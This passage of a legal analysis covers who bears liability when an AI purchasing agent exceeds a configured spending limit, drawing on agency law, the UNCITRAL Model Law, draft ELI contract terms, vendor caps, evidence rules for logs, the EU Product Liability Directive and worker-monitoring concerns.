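Agency law has long protected people in supplier B's position. A representative who appears to have authority normally binds the company, unless the other side knew or should have known of the limit on that authority. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides, applies this rule to an order from a user's authenticated account. This application is uncertain because the definition of agency quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) requires two persons, and software is not a legal person. Courts would have to apply the rule by analogy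 or reach the same result by treating the agent as the company's tool.

Article 8 of the Model Law, which states may leave out, gives the manufacturer a narrow way to escape. Supplier B could not rely on the order if both of these were true:

- The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the agent's action.
- Supplier B knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

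An increase of €26,000 would probably fail both tests, since the order is an ordinary one somewhat over the limit. An order for 13,000 units from a customer that had never bought more than 1,500 might pass both. UNCITRAL's guide says the drafters had in mind outcomes where the company would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

The two companies could settle the matter in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. Under one option, a company is not bound by an "unexpected outcome" of its system if it promptly tells the other side, but is bound if it does not. The result for E5 depends on how the contract defines "unexpected outcome".

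| Definition of an unexpected outcome | Would it include E5? |
| --- | --- |
| An action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract | Only if the contract states R1 |
| An action that the parties could not reasonably expect | Probably not |
| An action that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Possibly, even if supplier B had never seen R1 |

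A supplier should be wary of a definition based on the user's own settings, because the supplier could lose a sale over a limit it cannot see. Stating R1 in the contract is fairer, but supplier B would then know that increases just under €20,000 need no buyer's approval, and a salesperson might suggest such increases.

The notice requirement is another reason to reconcile the records every night, since a monthly comparison might find E5 too late for prompt notice. The manufacturer would also have to show that its agent made the change, since these terms cover only automated systems. If it cannot show this because three buyers share the agent's account, it probably has to pay for the goods. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent* says that many apparent disputes about whether a contract exists are really about who acted and with what authority.

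### What lawyers advise on vendor contracts

If the vendor's software caused the breach, the manufacturer will want the vendor to pay. Foley warns that standard contracts for AI products usually cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often one year's subscription. They also tend to exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the immediate damage, such as lost production.

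Suppose the manufacturer pays €15,000 a year for the agent. The spoiled adhesive was worth €12,000, and the shortage stopped a production line at a cost of €90,000. Even if the vendor admits fault, the manufacturer may recover only the €12,000. Removing the exclusion but leaving the cap would raise this to €15,000, out of a total loss of €102,000, so the manufacturer has to negotiate both clauses.

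Foley advises manufacturers to seek a realistic cap, exceptions to the exclusion, protection against third-party claims and suitable insurance. The contract should also include the agent's limits and specify who checks the input data and who bears the loss if the manual override is unavailable. A vendor may reasonably charge more for accepting these risks, or refuse to cover mistakes in limits the customer set.

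Foley recommends giving the manufacturer a right of access to the logs and requiring the vendor to cooperate in audits. The manufacturer needs these rights in the contract because the Model Law does not create them. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that a third-party provider may hold information about how a system works and that the law may protect that information from disclosure.

A contract clause that promises only "access to logs" is too vague to be much use in a dispute. The contract should specify the fields, retention period, delivery deadline and format, and should continue the right of access after the subscription ends. It should also let an outside auditor choose which records to examine, because a vendor's selection can be incomplete, as the first set of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation was.

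Good records do not protect a vendor from every claim. Mondaq's *Authorizing agentic payments* reports that Visa requires payment platforms to verify a user's instructions, enforce the limits on what the user delegated and preserve transaction records. A platform that complies may avoid Visa's fines, but customers can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

### Logs as evidence in court

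A court first decides whether it may consider a log, and then how much to believe it. In US federal courts, whoever presents a log must show that it is what they claim. They can do this by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has often been able to replace a witness for this purpose.

The rule against hearsay restricts the use of statements made outside court, and it mostly concerns statements by people. US courts have generally held that an entry a machine produces on its own, such as the time of a booking, is not hearsay. A buyer's typed comment can be hearsay, but a court can usually admit it as a business record if the company made it at the time as part of its normal work. Text from a language model is harder to classify. If the agent's log includes the sentence "Supplier A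 agreed to a lower price", a court may accept that the log is genuine but still have no good reason to believe the sentence.

Hashes help to show that a record is genuine. The official notes to the US rule on certified copies describe matching hash values as the usual way to show that a copy is identical to the original. In the EU, if a timestamp comes from a provider qualified under the eIDAS regulation on electronic trust services, the law presumes that its date is accurate and that the data have not changed since. This gives a European manufacturer a reason to use such a provider for its anchors. A law in the US state of Vermont creates similar presumptions for records registered on a blockchain, but expressly excludes the truth of their contents.

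In the British Post Office scandal, courts trusted computer records too readily. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that staff of its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch data without the branch's knowledge. A hash chain with outside anchors could have exposed later changes to the stored data, but not shortfalls that were false when first recorded. The defendants also needed access to the records of known faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

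### Who bears the loss when a record is missing

The party that makes a claim usually has to prove it, so a missing record tends to hurt whoever needed it. The manufacturer is still bound by the order even though E5 is missing from the agent's log, because supplier B can prove its claim with the order message and its own acknowledgement. But if the manufacturer sues its vendor over the same event, it needs evidence of what the software did, so the missing record helps the vendor.

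The burden of proof can depend on the kind of claim. Under the CMR, an international convention on cross-border road transport, the carrier is liable for damage between collection and delivery unless it proves an exception. For the spoiled adhesive, the manufacturer would have to show that the goods were sound at collection and damaged on arrival, and the carrier would need its own temperature records to defend itself. The convention limits compensation by weight. According to UNCITRAL's guide, Article 8 of the Model Law does not allocate the burden of proof, so national law determines who must show that an action was unexpected.

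Courts can also penalize a party that loses evidence. In US federal courts, a judge can act when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept for expected litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve, and cannot replace. The judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it. This rule covers only records that existed and were lost, so it would not apply to E5 if the harness never wrote a record.

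A contract can close part of this gap. The manufacturer and its vendor could agree that if the vendor cannot produce a required record within ten days, a court or arbitrator should presume the disputed fact against the vendor. The term should exempt records lost for reasons outside the vendor's control, or the vendor will probably reject it.

### What the EU Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has stronger rules on missing evidence, but they would not help the manufacturer recover its loss. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

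Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers injury and damage to property, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The spoiled adhesive, the added freight and the stopped production line all fall outside it, so the manufacturer has to rely on its contracts and on national law.

However, the manufacturer could face such a claim itself. Suppose it used the adhesive without noticing the damage, and a ladder made with it collapsed under a customer. The customer could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose any records of how the adhesive had been stored and transported, including the log of E3. If the manufacturer had these records and withheld them, the court would presume that the ladder was defective.

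### Objections to logs as a means of accountability

One objection is that a log can shift blame to the nearest employee. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". An approval record makes this easy, because it may contain the only human name in the log. If a buyer had approved E3, managers might blame the buyer for the spoiled adhesive and never examine the lane table.

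Nian and colleagues propose recording the whole chain of responsibility, from the user through the agent and its tools to the outside service. The text that the approver saw matters too. If the buyer's screen listed L-48 as refrigerated, the record is a defense for the buyer. This approach works only if the buyer can access the record. The people convicted in the Post Office cases could not get the evidence that would have helped them.

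Another objection is that companies may record less to limit their exposure. A detailed log can show a customer's lawyer that managers knew the gate lacked R2 and did nothing. Foley responds that a company needs its logs both to defend itself and to pursue its vendor. Recording less also would not remove the copies held by suppliers and carriers. This argument is good for the manufacturer but weaker for a vendor whose liability is already capped and whose logs would mainly help its customers. A vendor may need a contractual or regulatory duty to keep full records, but the AI Act's logging duties probably do not cover a purchasing agent.

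A company can also use the log to monitor its workers. The record that shows whether a buyer approved E5 can also show how quickly each buyer approves orders, how often they refuse and when they take breaks. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects, keeps and redacts evidence, but this leaves open who may use the evidence against an employee. In Germany, a works council, the employees' elected body, has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor behavior or performance. The manufacturer could agree with the council that managers may open approval records only to investigate a specific order, and never to rank buyers. The manufacturer cannot remove the monitoring entirely, because the times and screen texts that could clear a buyer of blame also show how that buyer works.
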